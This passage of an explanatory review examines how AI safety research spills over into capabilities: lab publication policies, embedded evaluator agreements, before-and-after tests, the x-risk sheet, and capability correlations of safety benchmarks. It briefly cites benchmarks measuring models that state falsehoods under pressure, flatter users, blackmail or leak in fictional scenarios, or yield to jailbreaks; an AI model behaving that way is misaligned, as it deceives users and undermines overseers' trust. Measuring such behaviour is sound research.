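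Safety researcher Stephen Casper would often avoid work that is too dangerous to publish, because it could still be misused or copied if kept secret. He would leave any exceptions to people who don't stand to profit from the work. He also says that many methods for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their task, and that publishing these methods is especially valuable because they are unlikely to speed up capabilities and developers have little commercial reason to invent them.

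Nanda and Casper both move the decision to the start of a project, when funders also have to make it. That works when the danger is visible from the beginning, as with a project to make training cheaper. It works less well for the kind of research MIRI described, where nobody can tell at the start whether a theory will end up like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Nanda concedes that the harm can be hard to foresee, which is why he keeps his question for the end. But a reviewer who asked only about direct help would have passed the induction-heads paper, since it clearly added to people's understanding of models.

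The blogger 1a3orn argues that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory that one big insight will complete. If it is more like a software library, it improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if developers could by then look inside their models fairly easily, and did. This argument is hard to reconcile with Soares's closed community, which would have far fewer users. The disagreement is partly about how interpretability progresses, and people who expect one decisive insight have more reason to accept a small, closed group.

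Several people who replied to Hobbhahn and Chan thought they worried too much. One argued that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that almost any publication helps safety more in relative terms. That depends on how people use the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 500 interpretability researchers and 20,000 capability researchers. A finding that saves each group ten years of work in total saves each interpretability researcher an average of 2% of a year's work, and each capability researcher 0.05%. But if everyone uses a tool that makes them 1% faster, both groups speed up by 1% and the small field loses its advantage. The argument is therefore good for findings that solve a particular problem once, but poor for general-purpose tools, which are what 1a3orn wants to spread.

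The same commenter would withhold a result only on a specific suspicion that it could be dangerous. In the commenter's analogy, a physicist who sees that a particular finding could help build a bomb should keep quiet about it, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve almost nothing. Another commenter replied that the early researchers on nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons either. Neither had measured the effect of publishing norms, but the second commenter guessed that they could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%. The first agreed that the effect could be substantial, but expected the norms to slow interpretability as well and to do more harm than good overall.

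### Spillover and trade secrets

MIRI and Conjecture could at least claim that they gained little commercially from withholding research. Safety and commercial motives are harder to separate at companies whose main business is selling AI models. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish capability work because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI, but it publishes a lot of interpretability and alignment research. An outsider can't learn much about its motives from this, since a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would also keep its training methods private and publish research that makes it look responsible.

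The statement divides research by purpose, as the funders' exclusion clauses do, so it has the same weakness. Under it, the induction-heads paper counts as safety research regardless of its effect on capabilities. People who discussed the case in 2023 disagreed about how separate safety and capabilities research were at Anthropic. One suspected that the company's interpretability team felt considerable pressure to produce work that would excite the rest of the company, which often meant work that improves capabilities. Another expected the team to choose its own research, with the company influencing it mainly through hiring and culture.

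Google DeepMind's tighter rules are more openly commercial. After speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had made it harder to publish. The main changes, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), were a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind today releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind nearly all current language models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

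Both kinds of secrecy would apply to a paper on cheaper training, but they differ in other cases. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models in a bad light and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Someone worried about spillover would usually want such papers published, because they show where models fail. Conjecture excludes embarrassing information from its infohazard policy, which guards against using the policy this way. If a company found a cheap way to stop models from giving dangerous answers, it might keep the method to itself as a selling point, while a safety researcher would want every competitor to adopt it.

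The two motives also lead to different choices about who inside the company can see a result. A firm protecting its trade secrets gives a new training trick to its own model developers straight away, whereas Conjecture's rules keep a secret project secret from colleagues who don't need to know about it. An embargo like DeepMind's may delay spillover to other companies, by six months at most for any one paper and by less if someone else finds the same thing sooner. It doesn't delay spillover within Google, which trains some of the most capable models in the world. An assessor therefore shouldn't count a laboratory's plan to keep a result private as evidence of low spillover without asking what else that laboratory builds.

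Commercial secrecy also hinders outside research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a company that makes AI tools for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would have released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new restrictions.

DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the rules, as MIRI had expected to under its own policy. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki, which counted research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind made 49% of these hires in 2022–23 but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But current and former employees gave Nolan several other reasons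 for the recent departures, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. The effect of the publication rules can't be separated from these other causes using Zeki's figures.

| Organisation | Default | Who decides on release | Main stated or reported reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Results stay internal | Not specified | Possible spillover; freer thinking among staff | Main effort now goes to communication and policy; unclear whether the default still applies |
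| Conjecture, 2022 | Secret if a project could conceivably advance capabilities | All project members and most of the trusted outsiders | Spillover only | Company winding down; no successor policy |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capability work mostly unpublished | Not specified | Spillover | Still seems to describe what it publishes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Six-month embargo on strategic generative-AI papers | Several staff members | Competition | Apparently in force; Nolan's August 2026 article mentions no reversal |

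### What outside evaluators may publish

In 2026 the largest laboratories began to let outsiders study their models from the inside, which raised the question of who controls what the outsiders write. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, received access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work permanently inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

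In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Under these agreements, the outside evaluators decide whether to publish, and the laboratory can only remove material or, in OpenAI's case, ask them to wait. At Conjecture, by contrast, outsiders had to approve a release before insiders could make it. The agreements make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome finding, but they also mean that spillover gets attention only if the evaluator raises it or the company treats it as a matter of confidentiality. For example, an evaluator who found a way to get much better performance out of a model would have learned something that other developers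 want, apart from any effects of publishing the test results themselves.

A right to redact "confidential information" could cover that technique or a figure that would hurt sales. Readers of the report would see the same gap either way. If the company had to label each cut as commercial, security-related or likely to advance capabilities, readers could at least count how often it gave each reason.

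## Testing a method's effect on general capabilities

Researchers who already have a working method can train a model with it and check whether the model became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika want anyone who claims to improve safety to do this and report the result. The researcher measures how much the method improves its safety metric and how much it changes scores that correlate with general capabilities. Their examples are reward in Atari games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those were sensible choices in 2022, but for a language model today, tests of coding, reasoning and long tasks would be closer to what developers care about.

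The last step is to check whether safety improved by more than the capability gain alone would predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it trained on. The usual score is the chance that the detector rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy against their detection scores, and among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be better detectors. Building a more accurate classifier therefore usually raises the detection score, even without any work on detection. In their view, a method that improves detection only in this way makes the model no safer than it would have been by default. But the plot also showed that detection could improve without much change in accuracy.

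In a January 2023 interview, excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Sam Altman said that capabilities and alignment sound like separate directions but are "almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. The chart supports his claim for ordinary models, where the two scores rise together. It also shows that researchers can improve safety without a matching gain in capabilities, at least for one safety problem in image classifiers.

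For a fair comparison, the two models should differ only in the method. If a safety method involves an extra week of training on new data, some of any capability gain will come from the extra week, so the researcher should compare the result with a model that got an extra week of ordinary training. The capability tests should also be hard enough to leave room for higher scores. A model that already scores 98% can't gain more than two points, however much more capable it becomes.

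### A worked example

Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point on accuracy comes with 1.6 extra points on anomaly detection. Two teams start from the same model, which scores 76 on accuracy and 80 on anomaly detection. These numbers are invented.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 80 to 88 | 80 to 90 |
| Accuracy | 76 to 76.1 | 76 to 81 |
| Detection gain predicted from accuracy | 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 | 1.6 × 5 = 8 |
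| Excess over the prediction | 8 − 0.16 = 7.84 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

B's differential gain is about a quarter of A's, because any equally accurate model would have had most of B's improvement. B has the better safety score, so a paper that reported only detection would make it look like the better method.

B raised accuracy by five points, so its excess of 2 doesn't mean it has little spillover. The excess means only that detection rose somewhat more than that gain would explain. An assessor who wants no spillover would reject B. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers also report whether their method leaves general capabilities roughly unchanged, as A does.

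Unlike a ratio of safety to capability, the excess uses only the changes in the two scores, so it doesn't depend on where the assessor sets zero on the capability scale. But it does depend on the figure of 1.6, which the assessor has to estimate from the scores of many other models. If the true figure is 2.2, B's excess becomes −1, which means B has made the model less safe than an ordinary model of the same accuracy. A's excess barely changes, to 7.78, because A has little effect on capability. Such methods are easy to judge even with a rough estimate of the figure.

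The scores are also subject to chance. If the accuracy test has 1,000 questions, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 1.35 points, so A's gain of 0.1 can't be distinguished from zero. An error of that size in the accuracy gain would shift the excess by about 2.2 points, which would hardly matter for A but could eliminate B's excess. The straight line is a simplification too, because detection can't exceed 100. Near the top, each extra point of accuracy must eventually add less detection, so an assessor who kept using 1.6 would overestimate the gain from ordinary progress and give safety methods too little credit.

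### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's appendix contains a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill out and attach to their papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or some similarly permanent catastrophe. Six of the 15 questions are about spillover. Two of these call for a written answer:

- "How does this improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?"
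- What is a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks"?

The other four are boxes to tick if the answer is yes:

- Does the work advance tasks that were already "the subject of usual capabilities research"?
- Does it improve or help research towards any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, planning, "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness"?
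- Is the skill "highly predicted by general cognitive ability or educational attainment" in people?
- Does it advance safety "along with, or as a consequence of, advancing other capabilities"?

Asking whether people with more general ability do better at a task is a quick substitute for a measurement. People who do well at school tend to be better at answering medical questions, so a benchmark of medical answers is likely to reward general ability. They aren't obviously more honest, so a benchmark of honesty may be measuring something else. But a language model's skills may not be correlated in the way a person's are. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the answer as some evidence, and they warn that no single answer on the sheet is decisive.

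The list of general goals is very broad. It includes helpfulness, so anyone using RLHF to build a better assistant would have to tick that box. The sheet also has a box for approaches that trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic value, since developers under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt them. On this view, the ideal project has to meet a fairly narrow requirement: it must have almost no effect on performance in either direction.

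The appendix also contains sheets filled out for five existing papers, which show how much the answers depend on the judgment of whoever fills them out. One paper introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for which actions are immoral. To run the experiments in reasonable time, its researchers changed a widely used software library so that it generated text from GPT-2, an early language model, more efficiently. According to the sheet, this "contributes to general capabilities research". Efficiency is on the list of general goals, but the box is left blank because other tools already gave similar speed-ups and the change made little difference. This argument from replaceability is probably a good one, but a reader who looked only at the boxes would not know that the answer was debatable.

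Outlier Exposure, a method that improves anomaly detectors by training them on varied examples of unusual data, is a similar case. According to the sheet, this research could feed into active learning, where a model picks the examples it would learn most from. If active learning greatly improved general capabilities, the safety work would have contributed to that. The box is blank here too, on the grounds that there had been little crossover so far. Hendrycks co-wrote both papers, so he was partly judging his own work.

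### Whether researchers used the sheets

The sheets don't seem to have become common. An early one appeared at the end of a paper on forecasting world events with AI. In 2022 a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk. This gave researchers a reason to write about the subject, but they didn't have to measure spillover to win.

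One forum critic thought that if sheets became common, they would mostly increase safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. They reminded the critic of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to fill out before running a study. Most students did what they wanted and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic expected researchers to do the same, since at this level of abstraction they can find a story in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk. The sheet in the forecasting paper did not persuade the critic, who had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI and had stopped because it didn't seem to matter for alignment.

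Someone who worked for Hendrycks answered that researchers would make such claims with or without a sheet. Without one, they make them in conversation or blog posts, where they can choose what to mention and tailor it to the audience. With a sheet, critics have a fixed text to challenge. The same person also had doubts about requiring sheets at every conference, and would have asked for them only from people who seek AI safety funding or say their paper is about AI safety.

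The filled-out examples partly support both sides. The checkboxes are nearly useless, as the critic feared, because a researcher can explain any of them away. The written answers are much better. For example, the answer to the "red teaming" question showed that a paper about morality in text games had made a language model run faster, which nobody would have guessed from its title.

### Effects that don't show up in the scores

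A before-and-after test works on methods that change a model, but much safety research doesn't change one. Anthropic's work on induction heads described components of existing models, so there was no "after" model to test, although the work later motivated capability papers. The test would also miss the faster sampling from GPT-2, which let researchers run the model more quickly but didn't change how well it performed.

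A method can also reduce the compute needed for training without improving the final score. If a model trained with the method reaches 76% accuracy after half the usual training, and the researchers report only that it and the baseline model both reached 76%, the result looks like zero spillover. But a developer could use the saved compute to train a larger model. Researchers can detect the saving by reporting scores at several points during training, or by fixing the amount of training compute in advance.

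A method's effect on large models is harder to measure because academic teams can usually afford to test only small ones. Suppose a method doesn't change a small model's score on a capabilities test but adds three points to the score of a model trained with a hundred times the computing power. The team would truthfully report no spillover, and a large laboratory would later find the gain. Testing several model sizes helps if the gain grows steadily with size, because the team can then extend the trend to larger models, but it helps much less if the gain appears suddenly at a size that only a few companies can train.

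Other people may also adapt a method that initially reduced performance. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attack by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. According to the sheet for the best-known version, this method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, and most real image classifiers don't use it. The test would show negative spillover. But later researchers improved the overall performance of language models with other forms of adversarial training. In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika dismiss this as a one-off gain with limited potential that wasn't part of the original work. They may be right about its size. But the original team was trying to make image classifiers robust, so it had no reason to look for gains in language models. The later researchers found them because they were looking for better performance. A test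 by a method's inventors is therefore likely to underestimate how much others can improve performance with it.

The largest omission from a before-and-after comparison of test scores is probably the method's effect on investment. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF, lost some performance on standard tests, which would have counted in its favour in such a comparison. But the same line of work led to ChatGPT, which attracted a great deal of money to the field.

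The scores leave out the spillover from all of these effects except the adaptation of costly methods, where they understate it. A measured capability gain is therefore fairly good evidence that a method has spillover, but a result of zero is much weaker evidence that it has none.

### Whether to avoid spillover altogether

If the test shows that a promising safety method also improves capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer researchers to work on something else. A commenter in the discussion under the Altman transcript objected that this would be a bad policy. He was apparently Christiano, since another participant mentions "your early work on human feedback". He argued that safety researchers would be giving up realistic approaches, such as RLHF and work on robustness, in return for small delays.

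Christiano would rather have ten units of safety and one of capability than one unit of safety and none of capability, where a unit of either is an advance that needs about the same amount of labour. A strict ratio of safety to capability favours the second project, because it has no capability gain. Christiano would instead put both effects on a common scale and subtract the harm of faster progress from the benefit of the safety gained. The second project then wins only if a unit of capability does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. He thought the harm was far smaller than that, and guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored spillover into capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

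A defender of the stricter policy replied that the net balance is a poor guide for making decisions, even if it may be the right thing to care about. Researchers have strong incentives to build impressive models and are good at persuading themselves that a particular capability will reduce risk later. If thousands of people do safety research, a rule to keep measured capability gains close to zero is harder to bend than a rule to weigh everything up. Christiano complained that he had not seen reasonable rough estimates in favour of so much caution, but the defender's argument doesn't really depend on such estimates, since it is that people would make them badly.

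The stricter policy is attractive only if there is enough other work to do, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say there is. They list twelve research problems and give seven of them their highest rating for neglectedness, including honesty and teaching models not to seek power. They acknowledge that the ratings are rough, and a neglected problem can still have spillover. They would consider one of the seven, using AI to improve political leaders' judgment, less promising if its spillover proved hard to avoid, and they place a similar condition on another, making AI systems better at cooperating. The list shows that safety researchers wouldn't run out of topics, but not that the topics with less spillover would reduce risk as much as the ones they gave up.

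The forum user dan h applied the standard to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had worked on training language models with examples chosen to make them fail. The user had seen no experiment showing that such training could be done with little spillover into general capabilities, and pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had been doing similar work before Redwood started. Defences against some automatic attacks did seem separable from general capabilities. Two "robustness" projects can therefore differ in their effect on general capabilities, which is a good reason to test individual methods instead of approving or rejecting a whole field.

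Christiano and the defender also disagreed about what the test should measure. Christiano noted that unreliability and confident falsehoods are major obstacles to selling AI, so any work that really fixes them makes products more valuable. If that counts as spillover, hardly any useful safety research is free of it. The defender counted only general skills such as reasoning, planning and prediction, and thought that the effect of making AI easier to sell was very small by comparison. But the defender's own example of serious harm was InstructGPT, which had supposedly hastened ChatGPT's release and sent billions of dollars into AI. That harm came largely through commercial success. Anyone who finds the example convincing should want a test that also counts commercial effects, though by Christiano's argument little safety work could pass it.

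Hendrycks and Mazeika disagreed less with Christiano about building more capable models in order to study safety problems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and use the results when they arrive. Christiano was sympathetic, because the capability gain is larger when it is the project's aim and most of the safety work could wait until such models exist. But permanently avoiding any research with a capability side effect would mean that some easy and useful safety work never gets done.

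A before-and-after test can't settle whether a project is worthwhile when the capability it improves is what the safety researchers want. In the discussion under *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a commenter defended speeding up the skills that would make AI systems useful for alignment research, while accepting that the spillover isn't zero and that faster AI progress is bad. A test of such a project would find the capability gain everyone expected, but the commenter and his opponents would still have to decide whether the help with alignment was worth the time lost to faster AI progress.

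## Checking whether a safety benchmark measures capability

A before-and-after test needs a finished method and a model to try it on, but an assessor often has only a proposal. The proposal usually names the benchmark the team hopes to improve. If more capable models already do better on that benchmark, the team might succeed simply by making its model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks have this problem by comparing the scores of dozens of existing models. It extends to language models a comparison that two of its coauthors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had made for image classifiers. Its main measure, the capabilities correlation, is the rank correlation across models between scores on a safety benchmark and a general capability score.

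### Calculating the correlation

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which cover reasoning, common sense, knowledge and mathematics. Ten points can be a huge difference on one benchmark and a small one on another, so the researchers first standardise each column:

standardised score = (model's score − average score on that benchmark) ÷ standard deviation on that benchmark

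They then use principal component analysis to combine the columns into one number per model. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. That weighted sum is the first principal component:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. If there were only two benchmarks and they were positively correlated, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation above average in common sense would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.06.

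Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance in the base models' scores and 70.8% in the chat models'. The chat figure is about what one would expect given how strongly the benchmarks' scores are correlated. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had the reported average correlation of 67.5%, the component would explain about 70% of the variance.

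A simple average would probably have worked nearly as well, as one of the researchers said he suspected in the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary of the study. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives some support for this, since its capability scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with one from the research group Epoch AI across 504 models. However, none of the 12 benchmarks tests coding or long tasks, which matter a great deal to developers today.

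The last step is to compare the capability scores with the scores on a safety benchmark, which the researchers first reverse where necessary so that higher always means safer. They use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if both rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety benchmarks:

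| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² | Rank on benchmark Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 36 |

For X, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8, so the more capable models are mostly safer. For Y, ρ = 1 − (6 × 36) ÷ 120 = −0.8, so the more capable models are mostly less safe. Five models are far too few to rely on, because two unrelated rankings would have a ρ of 0.8 or more by chance about one time in 15.

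Ren and colleagues also calculated a "compute correlation", which replaces each model's capability score with the amount of computation used to train it. Where that amount was unknown, they estimated it as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The compute correlation is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks.

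### What the 2024 study found

Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability. These are some of the results for chat models, written as percentages, so that 78.7% means a ρ of 0.787:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
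| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that a language model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG | Resists machine-generated attack text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
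| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

TruthfulQA was about as closely correlated with general capability as the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, are with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Hendrycks himself had helped create ETHICS, one of the worst benchmarks on this measure.

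The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to how closely their scores correlated with capabilities. AdvGLUE, for example, consists of questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test, with typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to trip up a model. Its capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the matching parts of GLUE, so the adversarial changes hadn't separated robustness from capability. Jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also measure robustness to attack, but their capabilities correlations were negative.

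Calibration shows how much can depend on the formula. One measure, root mean square calibration error, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy directly. Another, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. In the chat models, calibration had a correlation of 20.1% by the first measure and 95.5% by the second. (These two figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rather than with the capability score.)

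The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a "refinement" term, which gets smaller as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only in the refinement term, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. The first model gets a much better Brier score (lower is better) only because it is more accurate. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. The first measure has some of the same problem. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9%, above the researchers' threshold for "low".

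Safetywashing can therefore happen without anyone lying. A developer trains a larger model, reports a better score on a test with "truthful" or "ethics" in its name, and readers take it for progress on safety. For example, Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind reported scores on part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result. In that part, the passage contains the answer to each question, and the correlation with capability was 76.8%. BBQ includes these questions for comparison with its ambiguous questions, which are the real test of bias. Researchers applying for grants may be similarly tempted to describe ordinary capability work in terms of a safety benchmark that it happens to improve.

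### Results on newer models

The 2024 study used open models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, all far weaker than today's. The closest large follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for its main analysis. It compared individual benchmarks with each other instead of using a single capability score. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour had stronger correlations, in absolute value, with capability tests than with other kinds of safety tests. But the average difference was only 0.04, so it is safer to say that these tests have about as much in common with capability tests as with other safety tests. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

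Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The problem that the 2024 study described was still present in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with BBQ accuracy as its only bias benchmark.

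Scores on tests of how models behave, as opposed to what they know, have mostly shown weak or negative relationships with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour, the correlation between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots was only about 0.10. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, includes much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

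One exception is *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers. In it, models that were better at following instructions also tended to be safer. These studies used different measures of capability, so none exactly repeats the 2024 calculation. But together they make it fairly likely that its main finding still holds: some safety tests mostly track capability and others don't.

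### What an assessor can infer

Suppose a team asks for money to raise a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60. The team could train a generally better model, which would be capability spillover. It could train the model on lists of common misconceptions, which might raise the score without improving much else. Or it might find a way to stop the model from repeating popular errors that it can already identify as false. The correlation of 81.2% shows that the first approach tends to work, but not which approach the team will take. It is therefore a reason to ask for capability tests before and after the intervention, not to reject the project.

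The correlation is more useful for estimating the project's benefit than its spillover. Even if the team causes no spillover, a high correlation suggests that the same safety gain would come from general capability progress without the project. Ren and colleagues mainly intend the correlation to be used this way, because they want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models become more capable.

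Ren and colleagues think that norms such as testing a method on one fixed model are too weak to prevent this problem. Early research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used scores that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work went back to scores that didn't. If a benchmark becomes popular, someone will eventually raise the score by building a better model. That is a risk for a project whose main product is a new benchmark, but a weaker argument against a project that only uses an existing one.

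The inference also doesn't apply to every kind of test. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to improve, from "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is supposed to track capability, so a low correlation would suggest a problem with the test.

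Scalable oversight is a harder case. The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY are not enough to support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that many of the field's methods tend to be repackaged capability work. GPQA was created to provide hard questions for oversight experiments, though developers now also use it to advertise new models. Such an experiment might measure how often a non-expert reaches the right answer with an AI system's help, which is different from the system's own score. Ren and colleagues didn't measure whether that rate rises with capability. Their criticism is fair for a team that counts a higher GPQA score as its result.

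### Why the correlation can mislead

A commenter under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that more capable models are often newer, and that newer models have probably had more safety training. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability even if capability did nothing for safety. *LPS-Bench* attributes the better results of commercial models partly to safety tuning, which is consistent with this explanation.

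Pooling models from different developers can badly distort the correlation between capability and safety. In an invented example, a small developer has three models with capability ranks of 1, 2 and 3, where 1 is the lowest, and safety ranks of 3, 2 and 1. A richer developer, which spends much more on safety, has three models with capability ranks of 4, 5 and 6 and safety ranks of 6, 5 and 4. The correlation is −1 within each developer, because the more capable models are always less safe, but about +0.54 across all six models.

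Real data show some of the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked at six developers with at least four models each. The correlations between knowledge and safety differed in sign between developers. They averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge scores could differ a lot in safety depending on who made them. One of the 2024 researchers agreed in the forum discussion that the correlations weren't causal. He or she thought the method made most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family.

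Safety training can also change a correlation after someone has measured it. On WMDP, a model counts as safer if it knows less about weapons. The commenter predicted that if developers start removing this knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation will weaken or even become positive. Desai and colleagues gave 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to answer 666 of them. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so a very capable model scored as if it lacked the knowledge.

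*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* even sets this kind of link between safety and capability as a goal. Ideally, researchers would find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If they succeed and every developer adopts the methods, safety and capability will be highly correlated because of past safety research. An assessor who saw only the correlation could wrongly conclude that the research had never been needed.

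The correlation also depends on which models are tested. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the 2024 study found a correlation of 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. Wang and colleagues compared scores on two tests for AI agents and found a correlation of −0.64 among their first seven models, but +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

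If a benchmark had nothing to do with capability, its correlation across 26 independent models would still fall between about −39% and +39% by chance in 19 cases out of 20. The true correlations for Discrim-Eval and GCG could therefore easily be zero, but the one for MT-Bench could not. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because the models weren't independent, with eight of the 26 being versions of Qwen 1.5.

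As with calibration, the result can depend on how the researchers score the test. Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was safe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that the model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

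The format of a test can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues found that they could predict which benchmarks would correlate better from whether a language model had graded the answers than from the concept the benchmarks were meant to measure. A multiple-choice safety test may therefore track capability partly because many capability tests are also multiple choice.

### Low correlations

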